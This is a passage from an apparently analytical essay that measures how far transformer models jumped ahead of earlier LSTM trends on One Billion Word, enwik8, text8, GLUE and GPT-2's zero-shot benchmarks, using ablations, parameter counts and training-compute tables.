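At that rate, the record perplexity would have fallen to 15.8 by September 2018, 31 months later. The transformer's 24.1 was about 1.7 years behind that trend. The same trend would have reached Transformer-XL's 21.8 around the middle of 2017, about when the transformer first appeared.

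Other baselines produce very different results. The period in the last row of this table ends just before the first transformer record and includes the 20 months in which no model beat the mixture of experts.

| Years used for the trend | Yearly fall in log-perplexity | Predicted, Sep 2018 | First transformer record | Predicted, Jan 2019 | Transformer-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2013 to Feb 2016 | 0.248 | 15.8 | 1.7 years behind | 14.6 | 1.6 years behind |
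| Dec 2013 to Jan 2017 | 0.196 | 20.2 | 0.9 years behind | 18.9 | 0.7 years behind |
| Feb 2016 to Jan 2017 | 0.075 | 24.7 | 0.3 years ahead | 24.1 | 1.3 years ahead |
| Feb 2016 to Sep 2018 | 0.027 | 28.0 | 5.6 years ahead | 27.8 | 9.0 years ahead |

None of these baselines is very good. The first is really one big step, and researchers could hardly repeat the move from CPUs to three weeks on 32 GPUs every two years. The last covers a period when few people were trying to lower the perplexity, so slow progress then doesn't show that progress had become difficult.

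Recurrent models may have had room to improve during that slow period. The mixture of experts trained for only ten passes, in less than a tenth of the GPU time that Jozefowicz and colleagues needed for their best LSTM. The ordinary two-layer LSTM's perplexity fell from 34.7 after ten passes to 30.6 after 100. The same percentage improvement would have brought the mixture to about 24.7, close to the first transformer record. This is only a rough guess, because the mixture had over four billion parameters and might have overfitted first.

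The sizes of the steps are more informative than the fitted lines. The 2016 LSTM lowered log-perplexity by 0.54. The first transformer record lowered it by 0.15, and the total drop from the mixture of experts to Transformer-XL was 0.25. The transformer ended a slow period, but an improvement less than half the size of an earlier one is weak evidence of a break in the trend.

The record fell more slowly after that. Two and a half years later, *H-Transformer-1D* (2021), which introduced a more efficient form of attention, still treated Transformer-XL as the previous record holder. *H-Transformer-1D* reported a lower perplexity with about a fifth of the parameters.

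### The ensemble record

The transformer looks less impressive if the series includes ensembles. Jozefowicz and colleagues reached a perplexity of 26.1 in February 2016 by averaging ten LSTMs. They lowered this to 23.7 by adding a model that counts word sequences, including sequences with gaps. That model scored a much worse 52.9 alone, but it evidently made different mistakes from the LSTMs.

The first version of Baevski and Auli's transformer did not beat this ensemble. The Mesh-TensorFlow model beat it only on validation text and with the rescaled predictions. Transformer-XL made the first clear improvement on the test set, almost three years after the ensemble, and even its large version lowered log-perplexity by only 0.08. The ensemble record had fallen from 43.8 to 23.7 between 2013 and 2016. At that rate, perplexity would have reached about 10 by January 2019, which puts Transformer-XL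 2.6 years behind the earlier trend.

A perplexity of 10 was never very plausible, and an ensemble is a clumsy way to get a good score. *Mesh-TensorFlow* puts this ensemble at more than 100 billion parameters, while NLP-progress lists 43 billion with a question mark. A single transformer with 0.8 billion parameters, far fewer than either estimate, scored better. As with French translation, efficiency improved much more than the best available score.

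### Training time, size and vocabulary

Baevski and Auli trained their model for much longer than the mixture-of-experts LSTM was trained. Their record run made 975,000 updates of up to 262,000 words each, or roughly 330 passes through the corpus. A smaller run, with about 80 passes on 32 GPUs, reached a perplexity of 26.8. Quadrupling the text per update lowered that to 25.4, and enlarging the model lowered it to 24.1. On a log scale, these two changes account for about 70% of the improvement over the mixture-of-experts LSTM.

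In the smaller runs, whether the transformer beat the recurrent mixture of experts depended on how it handled the vocabulary. It did better with adaptive inputs, which give rare words shorter vectors. With word pieces, its best perplexity was 28.3, slightly worse than the mixture of experts' 28.0, although it had made about eight times as many passes over the training data.

The transformer's advantage is clearer against an ordinary LSTM. Baevski and Auli also trained a version that builds its input vectors from the spelling of words, as the 2016 LSTM did. It reached a perplexity of 26.9 after about 80 passes over the training data, compared with the LSTM's 30.0, a difference of 0.11 in log-perplexity. The two models also differed in depth and in their output layers, so attention may not explain the whole difference.

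After ten passes over the training data, a Mesh-TensorFlow transformer with 0.37 billion parameters scored 28.9 and one with 0.67 billion scored 26.8, so matching the mixture of experts at ten passes took a model between those sizes. These are validation scores, but validation and test scores differed by only about 0.1 in Baevski and Auli's experiments.

Those runs also suggest that a billion words was becoming a small corpus. Increasing the transformer from 2.5 to 4.9 billion parameters improved perplexity by only 0.1 before the rescaling. The mixture-of-experts LSTM had also shown diminishing returns beyond about a billion parameters, but on a private corpus of 100 billion words it kept improving up to 68 billion parameters.

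A convolutional network did as well as self-attention on this benchmark. *Pay Less Attention with Lightweight and Dynamic Convolutions* (2019) replaced the attention in a transformer with a weighted average over nearby words, whose weights depend only on the current word. The resulting model reached a perplexity of 26.67 with 339 million parameters, compared with 26.73 for a self-attention model with 331 million. An earlier convolutional network by Dauphin and colleagues had scored 31.9 with 428 million parameters, so much of the improvement probably came from the rest of the transformer's design and the newer vocabulary layers.

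Recurrence also remained useful when combined with attention. Lei (2021), in *When Attention Meets Fast Recurrence*, added a small amount of attention to a fast recurrent network. The resulting model beat strong transformers on this corpus and two others with a third to a tenth of the training compute.

### Predicting shuffled sentences

The corpus contains about 768 million training words in 30.3 million sentences, or roughly 25 words per sentence. A word in a sentence of that length has 12 others before it on average. WikiText-103 articles, by comparison, average 3,600 words. Because the corpus's sentences are shuffled, the text before a sentence such as "She resigned on Tuesday" gives no clue to who "she" is.

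Chelba, Norouzi and Bengio (2017), in *N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation*, restricted an LSTM to a fixed number of preceding words and found that about 12 were enough to match an unrestricted one. An LSTM can carry information that far fairly easily, so the benchmark hardly tests the main weakness that self-attention was supposed to fix.

This probably helps explain why the first transformer record lowered log-perplexity by less on One Billion Word (0.15) than on WikiText-103 (0.35). Stronger competition from recurrent models is another likely reason, but the scores can't show how much each contributed.

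Surprisingly, carrying information between segments still helped Transformer-XL. Without it, the perplexity of a model with about 0.3 billion parameters rose from 25.2 to 27.1. Dai and colleagues attributed this to segments that begin in the middle of a sentence, where the first few words are hard to predict without the sentence's opening. Baevski and Auli avoided the problem by training on individual sentences, which may be why their model came within 0.03 in log-perplexity of a Transformer-XL of the same size.

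## Character-level records on enwik8 and text8

A 64-layer transformer set character-level records on both enwik8 and text8 in August 2018. On enwik8 it scored 1.06 bits per character, well below the 1.23 of a well-tuned LSTM but only slightly below the 1.08 that an LSTM had already reached with dynamic evaluation.

The table gives test scores in bits per character, which is already a logarithmic scale.

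| Date | Model | Parameters | enwik8, plain | enwik8, dynamic evaluation | text8, plain | text8, dynamic evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jun 2016 | Multiplicative-integration LSTM | 17M (text8: 4M) | 1.44 | – | 1.44 | – |
| Jul 2016 | Recurrent highway network | 46M | 1.27 | – | 1.27 | – |
| Sep 2016 | HyperLSTM | 27M | 1.34 | – | – | – |
| Sep 2016 | Hierarchical multiscale LSTM | 35M | 1.32 | – | 1.29 | – |
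| Sep 2017 | Multiplicative LSTM | 46M | 1.24 | 1.08 | 1.27 | 1.19 |
| Mar 2018 | Three-layer LSTM | 47M | 1.23 | – | – | – |
| Aug 2018 | Transformer, 12 layers | 44M | 1.11 | – | 1.18 | – |
| Aug 2018 | Transformer, 64 layers | 235M | 1.06 | – | 1.13 | – |
| Jan 2019 | Transformer-XL, 12 layers | 41M | 1.06 | 1.01 | – | – |
| Jan 2019 | Transformer-XL, 24 layers | 277M | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.08 | 1.04 |
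| Apr 2019 | Sparse Transformer | 95M | 0.99 | – | – | – |
| May 2019 | Adaptive-span transformer | 209M | 0.98 | – | 1.07 | – |
| Sep 2019 | Tuned LSTM | 48M | 1.20 | 1.05 | – | – |
| Sep 2019 | Mogrifier LSTM | 48M | 1.15 | 1.01 | – | – |
| Nov 2019 | LSTM with one attention head | 52M | 1.08 | – | – | – |

Some of the scores dated 2016 probably come from later revisions of the papers. *HyperNetworks* (2016) lists the hierarchical multiscale LSTM at 1.40 on enwik8, but later papers list it at 1.32. The recurrent highway network's 1.27 may also come from a revision.

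The table leaves out a score of 1.19 on enwik8 from *Simple Recurrent Units for Highly Parallelizable Recurrence* (2017) because the score's date is unclear. The paper compares it with a type of result that first appeared in March 2018, so the score probably comes from a revision too. If it was published before August 2018, the transformer's lead over plain recurrent networks was 0.13 instead of 0.17.

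### Multiplicative LSTMs and dynamic evaluation

An ordinary LSTM multiplies its previous hidden state by the same weights whatever character it has just read. Krause, Murray and colleagues (2016), in *Multiplicative LSTM for sequence modelling*, made this step depend on the character. Their network first computes

$$m_t=(W_{mx}x_t)\odot(W_{mh}h_{t-1})$$

and then uses $m_t$ in place of $h_{t-1}$ in the usual LSTM equations. The product $W_{mx}x_t$ is a learned vector for the current character, and it rescales each entry of the transformed state.

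They expected this to help the network recover after a character it had predicted badly. To test it, they took the 10% of characters that were hardest to predict. The new network and an ordinary stacked LSTM both had a loss of about 6.3 bits on those characters, but on the next character the new network's loss was 2.26 bits and the LSTM's was 2.48.

Regularization made a bigger difference than the multiplicative LSTM's new design. The first version of the model scored about 1.42. In the revised paper, dropout lowered the score of a 22-million-parameter version from 1.44 to 1.28, and a larger version reached 1.24. Merity and colleagues then reached 1.232 with an ordinary LSTM trained for two days on one GPU.

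Dynamic evaluation helped about as much as dropout. In 2017, Krause and colleagues used it to lower the multiplicative LSTM's score from 1.24 to 1.08 on enwik8 and from 1.27 to 1.19 on text8. A neural cache is less suitable for character-level modeling because a single character means little, whereas weight updates can teach the network a whole name or phrase. The gain was twice as large on enwik8, probably because that corpus contains repetitive page markup. Even a version that updated only 250,000 added weights scored 1.13 on enwik8.

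### How to train 64 layers

Al-Rfou, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Character-Level Language Modeling with Deeper Self-Attention*, trained their transformers on separate segments of 512 characters. Networks with more than ten layers learned slowly and predicted poorly. The solution was to add auxiliary losses, which are extra predictions that the network has to make during training:

- It predicts the next character at every position in the segment, not just at the end.
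- Every layer makes its own predictions, not just the last layer.
- Each prediction also covers the character after next, at half weight.

The full training loss is roughly

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{l=1}^{64}w_l\sum_i\left[-\log P_l(x_{i+1}\mid x_{\le i})-\tfrac{1}{2}\log P_l(x_{i+2}\mid x_{\le i})\right]$$

where $P_l$ is the prediction from layer $l$. The weights $w_l$ of the lower layers shrink during training. Layer $l$ stops counting after a fraction $l/128$ of the training run, so layer 32 drops out a quarter of the way through. In the second half, only the last layer's predictions count.

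Al-Rfou and colleagues removed these features one at a time and measured the effect on text8 validation text:

| Version | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| Full 64-layer model | 1.062 |
| Without predictions at every position | 2.482 |
| Without predictions from intermediate layers | 1.158 |
| Without predicting the character after next | 1.068 |
| With the original transformer's position code | 1.069 |

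Predicting at every position matters most, because without it the network learns from one position in each segment instead of 512. LSTMs are normally trained this way too, so it gave the transformer no special advantage.

The intermediate-layer losses made the extra depth worthwhile. The full model's test score was about 0.07 higher than its validation score. If the same gap held without these losses, the 64-layer model would have scored about 1.23 on the test, worse than the 12-layer model's 1.18. However, the researchers kept the settings they had chosen for the full model, so better tuning might have recovered some of the lost performance.

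The 12-layer model has 44 million parameters, about as many as the LSTMs, so it is the fairer comparison. It beat the best plain LSTM in the table by 0.12 on enwik8 and 0.09 on text8. Those margins are about two-thirds of the 64-layer model's, so most of the larger model's lead did not depend on its size.

Long context also explained only part of the lead. With 64 characters of context, or about 11 words, the 64-layer model scored 1.26 on text8, almost the same as the multiplicative LSTM's 1.27. The score improved to 1.20 with 128 characters and 1.13 with 512, but 1,024 characters brought no further gain.

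### The size of the jump

Estimates of the jump on enwik8 range from one to seven years of prior progress. All three trends below end with the LSTM from March 2018, which scored 1.232.

| Starting point | Yearly fall | Predicted, Aug 2018 | 64-layer transformer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative-integration LSTM, 1.44 | 0.119 | 1.18 | 1.0 years |
| HyperLSTM, 1.34 | 0.072 | 1.20 | 2.0 years |
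| Recurrent highway network, 1.27 | 0.023 | 1.22 | 7.1 years |

The first row starts from *On Multiplicative Integration with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), whose model was small and had plenty of room to improve. The last row depends on the doubtful date of the highway network's score. One to two years seems more plausible than seven.

The jump looks much smaller when compared with results that used dynamic evaluation. In 2013, Graves used it to lower an LSTM's score from 1.67 to 1.33, and the multiplicative LSTM reached 1.08 four years later. At that rate, the score would have been about 1.02 in August 2018, so the 64-layer transformer was about half a year behind the trend. But this comparison is unfair because the transformer did not use dynamic evaluation.

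*Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues, 2019) provided a fairer comparison by applying dynamic evaluation to the largest Transformer-XL. The model's score fell from 0.993 to 0.940, about 0.7 years ahead of the trend for dynamic evaluation. It had six times as many parameters as the multiplicative LSTM, so even this lead can't be credited to the architecture alone.

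At similar sizes, the difference nearly disappears with dynamic evaluation. Melis and colleagues report that it improved a 12-layer Transformer-XL from 1.06 to 1.01, their tuned LSTM from 1.195 to 1.051, and their Mogrifier LSTM from 1.146 to 1.012. As on Penn Treebank, they took the Transformer-XL scores from other researchers.

A plausible explanation is that attention and dynamic evaluation both let a model reuse recent names and phrases, so a model with one gains less from the other. If so, much of the transformer's advantage on enwik8 came from better use of recent text. Without dynamic evaluation, LSTMs remained behind. In September 2019, a Mogrifier LSTM with 96 million parameters scored 1.122, slightly worse than the 12-layer transformer from a year earlier.

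### Later transformer records

Later transformers did not need the auxiliary losses. Dai and colleagues' 12-layer Transformer-XL matched the 64-layer model on enwik8 without them, using 17% of the parameters. Running it also took far less computation, since even the 24-layer version needed only 438 million operations per prediction, compared with about 120 billion for the 64-layer model.

In *Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers*, Child, Gray and colleagues (2019) found another way to train deep networks, by giving every layer a direct additive path to the output and using smaller initial weights in networks with more layers. Their 30-layer model read 12,288 characters at a time. To save computation, each position attended only to its own block of 128 characters and to the last 32 positions of each earlier block.

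The Sparse Transformer scored 0.99 with about a third as many parameters as the largest Transformer-XL. A version with full attention scored 1.00 but took more than twice as long per training step. Very distant text helped little. Raising the minimum context in the test from 6,144 to 12,160 characters improved the score by only 0.004.

In *Adaptive Attention Span in Transformers*, Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019) let each attention head learn how far back to attend, with a penalty for longer spans. The limit was 8,192 characters, but the average span in their small text8 model was 314. A few heads in the upper layers attended thousands of characters back, while the lowest layers used only nearby text. Their large model set new plain records of 0.98 bits per character on enwik8 and 1.07 on text8.

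The enwik8 record fell by 0.08 in the nine months after the first transformer record, or about 0.11 a year, which is within the range of the earlier LSTM trends. Progress then slowed, and the best score reached 0.95 in February 2021. The plain scores show a jump but no lasting change in slope.

### An LSTM with one attention head

Merity (2019) argued in *Single Headed Attention RNN* that researchers had given up on LSTMs too early. The model, SHA-RNN, is a four-layer LSTM with a single attention head that can look back over 5,000 characters. It also has a feed-forward layer similar to the transformer's. Only the query goes through a matrix multiplication, which keeps the computation for attention low.

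SHA-RNN scored 1.076 on enwik8 with 52 million parameters, after about 12.5 hours of training on one GPU. With an attention head in each of its four layers, it scored 1.068 but took more than twice as long per pass through the text. Without attention it scored 1.330, but that score exaggerates the benefit of attention, because Merity did not tune the version without it, and the LSTM from 2018 had reached 1.232.

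Merity doubted that progress would have stopped if Vaswani and colleagues had never published the transformer. Researchers and engineers tend to improve whatever is already successful. In 2019, for example, no well-supported software offered a fast LSTM with layer normalization, so anyone who wanted one had to write it. Merity asked what would have happened if someone had tried a single attention head two years earlier, but did not claim that transformers were useless.

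Comparisons of training compute give this argument some support. Lei later reproduced the 12-layer Transformer-XL and compared it with SHA-RNN and with SRU++, a fast recurrent network with attention.

| Model | enwik8 | Parameters | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, March 2018 | 1.23 | 47M | about 48 |
| Transformer-XL, 12 layers | 1.06 | 41M | 356 |
| Adaptive-span transformer, small | 1.02 | 39M | about 380–580 |
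| SHA-RNN, one head | 1.08 | 52M | about 13 |
| SHA-RNN, four heads | 1.07 | 54M | 28 |
| SRU++, one attention layer | 1.03 | 42M | 22 |
| SRU++, no attention | 1.19 | 42M | 20 |

SHA-RNN with four heads came within 0.01 bits per character of Transformer-XL in about a thirteenth of the GPU time. The real gap is probably smaller, because the GPUs differed and SHA-RNN used faster, lower-precision arithmetic. In a comparison with similar settings and the same precision, SRU++ reached Transformer-XL's validation score about five times as fast.

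However, these results support recurrence combined with attention, not recurrence alone. A single attention layer improved SRU++ by 0.16 and added only 10% to its training time. Language models with attention existed before the transformer, so researchers could have tried this combination earlier. But SHA-RNN's feed-forward layer and its way of computing attention came from transformers, so it is weak evidence about what would have happened without them.

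Training on one GPU also removes one of the transformer's main practical advantages, that it can easily use many processors at once. Laboratories with large clusters had good reason to prefer transformers, even if an LSTM took less compute on a desktop computer. Merity did not test a larger SHA-RNN, and by then the best transformer had reached 0.98 bits per character with 209 million parameters.

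Lei's larger models suggest that recurrent models could still compete at that size. An SRU++ with 195 million parameters scored 0.95 after 13 GPU-days, while an attention-only network with 114 million had needed 64 GPU-days to reach 0.98. But SRU++, like the QRNN and unlike an LSTM, shares much of the transformer's advantage in parallel training.

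## GLUE, GPT-2 and the effect of pretraining

The best GLUE score rose from 68.9 in spring 2018 to 88.5 in July 2019, above the human baseline of 87.1. Pretrained transformers set the main records from June 2018 onward. Because GLUE has no scores from before the transformer, their lead cannot be measured in years of prior progress. Experiments that changed either the architecture or the pretraining are more informative.

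The table gives the official score, which averages all nine tasks, and a second average that leaves out WNLI, a pronoun task with only 634 training examples. None of the original baselines did better on WNLI than always guessing the more common answer. A BiLSTM is a pair of LSTMs, one processing the text forward and the other backward.

| Date | System | Official score | Average without WNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
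| Apr 2018 | BiLSTM with ordinary word vectors | 63.9 | – |
| Apr 2018 | BiLSTM with ELMo | 66.4 | – |
| Apr 2018 | BiLSTM with ELMo and attention, trained on all tasks together | 70.0 | 71.0 |
| Before June 2018 | Best earlier result on each task, combined | – | 74.0 |
| Jun 2018 | GPT | 72.8 | 75.1 |
| Oct 2018 | BERT-Base | – | 79.6 |
| Oct 2018 | BERT-Large | 80.5 | 82.1 |
| Jun 2019 | XLNet (ensemble) | 88.4 | – |
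| Jul 2019 | RoBERTa (ensemble) | 88.5 | – |
| Oct 2019 | T5 | about 90 | – |
| – | Human baseline | 87.1 | – |

The best recurrent baseline had a GLUE score of 68.9 when GPT appeared. The 70.0 in the table comes from the revised GLUE paper by Wang and colleagues, which uses a corrected version of one task.

GPT, the first transformer in the series, gained 3.9 points over that baseline, and later transformers added another 15.7. So about four-fifths of the rise came after the switch to transformers. RoBERTa kept BERT's architecture and mainly trained for longer on about ten times as much text.

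GPT's 3.9 points also overstate its lead over earlier research, because Wang and colleagues did not tune their baselines for each task. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) reports an average of 74.0 for the best earlier results on each task, whichever system produced them, only 1.1 points below GPT. GPT scored below the earlier best at judging film reviews (91.3 against 93.2), recognizing paraphrases in news text (82.3 against 86.0) and deciding whether one sentence follows from another in RTE, a small dataset (56.0 against 61.7). The film-review record belonged to a multiplicative LSTM that read text byte by byte. GPT's novelty was that one design did nearly as well as, or better than, a collection of specialized systems.

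BERT-Large then beat GPT by 7.0 points on the GLUE average, excluding WNLI. Nearly half of that gain came from RTE, which has 2,500 training examples, and CoLA, a grammaticality task with 8,500. BERT gained 4.6 points on MNLI, an entailment task with 393,000 examples, and 1.8 on a similarly large set of paired questions. Small datasets, on which pretraining helps most, strongly influence an unweighted average.

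### How ELMo, ULMFiT, GPT and BERT pretrain and adapt

ELMo consists of two LSTM language models trained on One Billion Word. One predicts each word from the words before it and the other from the words after it. As Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, describe it, training maximizes

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left[\log P(t_k\mid t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})+\log P(t_k\mid t_{k+1},\dots,t_N)\right]$$

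ELMo then supplies word vectors to a separate network that researchers build for the task. The vector for word $k$ is a weighted sum of ELMo's layers:

$$\text{ELMo}_k=\gamma\sum_{j=0}^{L}s_j\,h_{k,j}$$

Here $h_{k,j}$ joins the forward and backward states at layer $j$. The task network learns the weights $s_j$ and the scale $\gamma$, while ELMo's weights usually stay fixed. In "The bat flew out of the cave", the vector for "bat" can reflect both "flew" and "cave", whereas an ordinary word vector is the same in every sentence.

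On GLUE, ELMo raised the simplest baseline's score from 63.9 to 66.4. Most of this gain came from CoLA, where the score rose from 15.7 to 35.0. A BiLSTM with attention, trained on all the tasks together, gained more from ELMo, rising from 65.6 to 70.0.

In January 2018, Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, adapted the whole pretrained network instead of using it as a source of word vectors. Their method, ULMFiT, starts from AWD-LSTM, the recurrent network that had set the Penn Treebank record in 2017:

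1. Train it on WikiText-103 to predict the next word.
2. Continue the same training on text from the task, ignoring the labels.
3. Add a small classifier and train on the labels, starting with the top layers and gradually including the lower ones.

The learning rate also falls by a factor of 2.6 from each layer to the one below. Without such precautions, the network tends to forget what it learned in pretraining.

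ULMFiT set records on six text-classification datasets, with error rates 18–24% lower than the previous best on three and 2–8% lower on the others. With 100 labeled film reviews and 50,000 unlabeled ones, it matched a model trained from scratch on 100 times as many labeled reviews. Howard and Ruder did not test it on GLUE, but their results showed before GPT that fine-tuning a whole pretrained language model worked.

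GPT applied a similar procedure to a transformer. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, trained a 12-layer network on more than 7,000 unpublished books to predict the next token. To judge a pair of sentences, they joined the two with a delimiter and passed them through the network as one text, so that words in the second sentence could attend to words in the first. A single new layer turned the final vector into an answer. During fine-tuning they updated all the weights and kept some of the original objective:

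$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{language model}}$$

GPT can use only the words to the left of each position. Devlin and colleagues wanted BERT to use the words on both sides at every layer, but this makes ordinary word prediction trivial, because information about a word can reach its neighbors in one layer and return to the word's own position in the next.

Their solution was to hide some words. They chose 15% of the tokens at random. They replaced 80% of those with a blank marker and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. If $M$ is the set of chosen positions and $\tilde{x}$ the altered text, the loss is

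$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}=-\sum_{i\in M}\log P(x_i\mid\tilde{x})$$

BERT's pretraining uses random and unchanged tokens as well as blanks because the blank marker never occurs in the fine-tuning tasks. BERT also learned to tell whether two passages were consecutive in the original document. It was trained on 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, about four times as much text as GPT. BERT-Base has 110 million parameters, about as many as GPT, and BERT-Large has 340 million. Fine-tuning works much as it does for GPT.

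### GPT with an LSTM, and GPT without pretraining

Radford and colleagues retrained GPT with an LSTM in place of the transformer. In a separate test, they trained the transformer on the tasks without pretraining. The average here covers eight GLUE tasks, again without WNLI. In STS-B, the model rates how similar two sentences are in meaning.

| Version | Average | MNLI (393,000 examples) | CoLA (8,500) | STS-B (5,700) |
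|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 74.7 | 81.8 | 45.4 | 82.0 |
| LSTM with pretraining | 69.1 | 73.7 | 30.3 | 71.8 |
| Transformer without pretraining | 59.9 | 75.7 | 18.9 | 30.9 |

Replacing the transformer with an LSTM lowered the score by 5.6 points, and removing pretraining lowered it by 14.8. The pretrained LSTM therefore scored 9.2 points higher than the transformer without pretraining.

The drops vary widely by task, though. STS-B alone accounts for 6.4 of the 14.8 points lost by removing pretraining. Without STS-B, the average drop is roughly 9.5 points from removing pretraining and 4.8 from removing the transformer. With enough labeled examples, the choice of architecture mattered more than pretraining. On MNLI, the largest task, removing the transformer lowered the score by 8.1 points, and removing pretraining lowered it by 6.1.

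The LSTM was also a fairly weak baseline, with a single layer of 2,048 units against the transformer's 12 layers. If its input vectors were as long as the transformer's, it had about 23 million weights outside the word embeddings, compared with about 85 million. Radford and colleagues do not report its perplexity, so it's unclear how much of the 5.6 points arose because the smaller, shallower network had learned less about English.

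"Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training" reports no results for an LSTM without pretraining, so its experiment can't show whether transformers benefit from pretraining more than LSTMs do. Wang and colleagues' simplest BiLSTM is a rough substitute. It averages about 63.4 on the same eight tasks, above the 59.9 of the transformer without pretraining. But it used pretrained word vectors, and its lead comes entirely from STS-B.

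### Pretrained encoders at similar perplexity

Peters and colleagues made a comparison that was more favorable to LSTMs. They pretrained four bidirectional models on One Billion Word, aiming for roughly equal perplexity, and used each, like ELMo, as a fixed source of word vectors. The last two columns are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Parameter counts and times cover only the layers that process context.

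| Encoder | Parameters | Perplexity | Time for 64 sentences | MNLI | Sentence parsing | Finding names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word vectors | – | – | – | 77.0 | 91.8 | 89.9 |
| LSTM, 2 layers | 76M | 39.7 | 66 ms | 79.6 | 93.9 | 91.7 |
| LSTM, 4 layers | 151M | 37.5 | 102 ms | 80.1 | 93.9 | 91.5 |
| Transformer, 6 layers | 38M | 40.7 | 22 ms | 79.4 | 93.7 | 91.1 |
| Gated convolutional, 16 layers | 67M | 44.5 | 29 ms | 78.3 | 92.9 | 91.2 |

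An LSTM did best on all three tasks and also on identifying who did what to whom in a sentence, but the margins over the transformer were small. On MNLI, the transformer scored 2.4 points higher than ordinary word vectors, and the two-layer LSTM scored 0.2 points higher than the transformer.

This conflicts with the GPT experiment, in which the LSTM scored 8.1 points lower than the transformer on MNLI. One reason may be that Peters and colleagues used much stronger LSTMs. Their two-layer version had twice as many parameters in its contextual layers as their transformer.

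The task networks may also matter. All four contained LSTMs, which could have made up for whatever the transformer's vectors lacked. GPT had no such second network, so its performance depended entirely on the pretrained model.

The training text also differed. One Billion Word's sentences are shuffled, so the ability to connect distant passages doesn't help a model trained on it. Radford and colleagues chose books because they contain long stretches of continuous text. They argued that LSTMs were limited to a short range, but they did not test whether this limit hurt the LSTM's performance by repeating the experiment on shuffled sentences.

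The context layers of the transformer and the convolutional network ran three to five times as fast as those of the two-layer LSTM on a single sentence, and 2.3 to 3 times as fast on a batch of 64. Peters and colleagues noted that their LSTM code was less well optimized, which explains some of this gap. They expected the faster designs to allow training on much larger collections of text.

### Direction and size in BERT

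A better pretraining task can improve a transformer without changing its size. BERT-Base is almost the same network as GPT except for the direction of attention, but its GLUE average without WNLI was 4.5 points higher.

Devlin and colleagues tested why BERT performed well by removing its innovations. On four GLUE tasks, BERT-Base averaged 88.1 on development data, which researchers use to compare versions of a model. Removing the training task of predicting whether two passages were consecutive lowered the average to 87.0. Also making the model read only from left to right, as GPT does, lowered it to 84.0. Most of the second drop came from recognizing paraphrases in news text, where the score fell from 86.5 to 77.5.

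Together, these changes lowered the average score by about 4 points, a drop nearly as large as BERT-Base's lead over GPT, though the two averages cover different tasks. BERT's larger training corpus seems to have helped less. The left-to-right version scored 82.1 on MNLI, the same as GPT, despite training on about four times as many words. This comparison is approximate because the BERT score is from development data and the GPT score is from the test set.

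Adding a BiLSTM on top of the left-to-right model during fine-tuning did not improve its GLUE results, but it raised F1 from 77.8 to 84.9 on SQuAD, which requires finding the answer to a question in a passage. The full BERT-Base scored 88.5. The BiLSTM was not pretrained, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a recurrent BERT would have performed.

Size had an even larger effect. On MNLI, a three-layer BERT scored 77.9, a six-layer version 81.9, BERT-Base with its 12 layers 84.4, and BERT-Large with 24 wider layers 86.6. Larger models also did better on the paraphrase task, which has only about 3,600 training examples. Devlin and colleagues believed they were the first to show convincingly that very large models help on such small tasks, provided the models have been sufficiently pretrained.

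The smallest and largest BERT models differ by 8.7 points on MNLI, slightly more than the 8.1 points between GPT and its LSTM version. Peters and colleagues' four-layer LSTM, with a specialized network on top, scored 80.1 on the MNLI test set, above the three-layer BERT's development score. The result of comparing a transformer with an LSTM therefore depends heavily on which transformer and which LSTM are compared.

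### GPT-2 on the perplexity benchmarks

GPT-2, published in February 2019, raises the same issue in language modeling. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained it on WebText, about eight million web pages linked from Reddit posts with a score of at least three. They removed Wikipedia articles. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), both the model and its training data were more than ten times the size of GPT's.

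Radford and colleagues then tested GPT-2 "zero-shot" on the standard benchmarks, without training it on any of the benchmarks' own text. The last two rows of the table are in bits per character (per byte for enwik8), and the others are perplexities.

| Benchmark | Earlier record | Smallest version, 117M parameters | Full GPT-2, 1,542M parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 46.5 | 65.9 | 35.8 |
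| WikiText-2 | 39.1 | 29.4 | 18.3 |
| WikiText-103 | 18.3 | 37.5 | 17.5 |
| One Billion Word | 21.8 | 75.2 | 42.2 |
| enwik8 | 0.99 | 1.16 | 0.93 |
| text8 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 0.98 |

Unlike BERT-Large-CAS's score on Penn Treebank, these perplexities are per word. GPT-2 splits text into smaller pieces, but Radford and colleagues divided the total loss by the benchmark's own number of words or characters. They also undid oddities such as detached punctuation, which improved GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points. The conversion is exactly reversible, so the scores still cover the original text.

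GPT-2's gains were largest on the smallest corpora. Log-perplexity fell by 0.76 on WikiText-2 and by 0.26 on Penn Treebank, even though the earlier Penn Treebank record used dynamic evaluation and GPT-2 did not. On WikiText-103, which has about 100 times as much training text as Penn Treebank, it fell by only 0.05.

Penn Treebank gives the clearest contrast with the architecture's own effect. Extending the 2014–2016 trend in plain scores to February 2019 gives a perplexity of about 49.2, so GPT-2's lead is

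$$\frac{\ln 49.2-\ln 35.8}{0.106}\approx3.0\text{ years}$$

A month earlier, Transformer-XL, trained only on Penn Treebank, had been nearly a year behind the same trend. It and GPT-2 are both transformers, so the roughly four-year difference between them must come from GPT-2's extra text and size, plus smaller differences in design. An LSTM trained on WebText would also have benefited from the extra text, but Radford and colleagues don't report one.

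GPT-2 did badly on One Billion Word. Its perplexity of 42.2 was almost twice the record and close to the 43.7 of a modest LSTM from 2016. The smallest version scored 75.2, well behind even the 2013 record of 51.3. Radford and colleagues suggested two likely reasons. The benchmark has the largest training set, so models trained on it can benefit most from learning its style. Its sentences are also shuffled, which removes the long context that GPT-2 had learned to use. OpenAI's announcement tabulated only the new records and so omitted this result.

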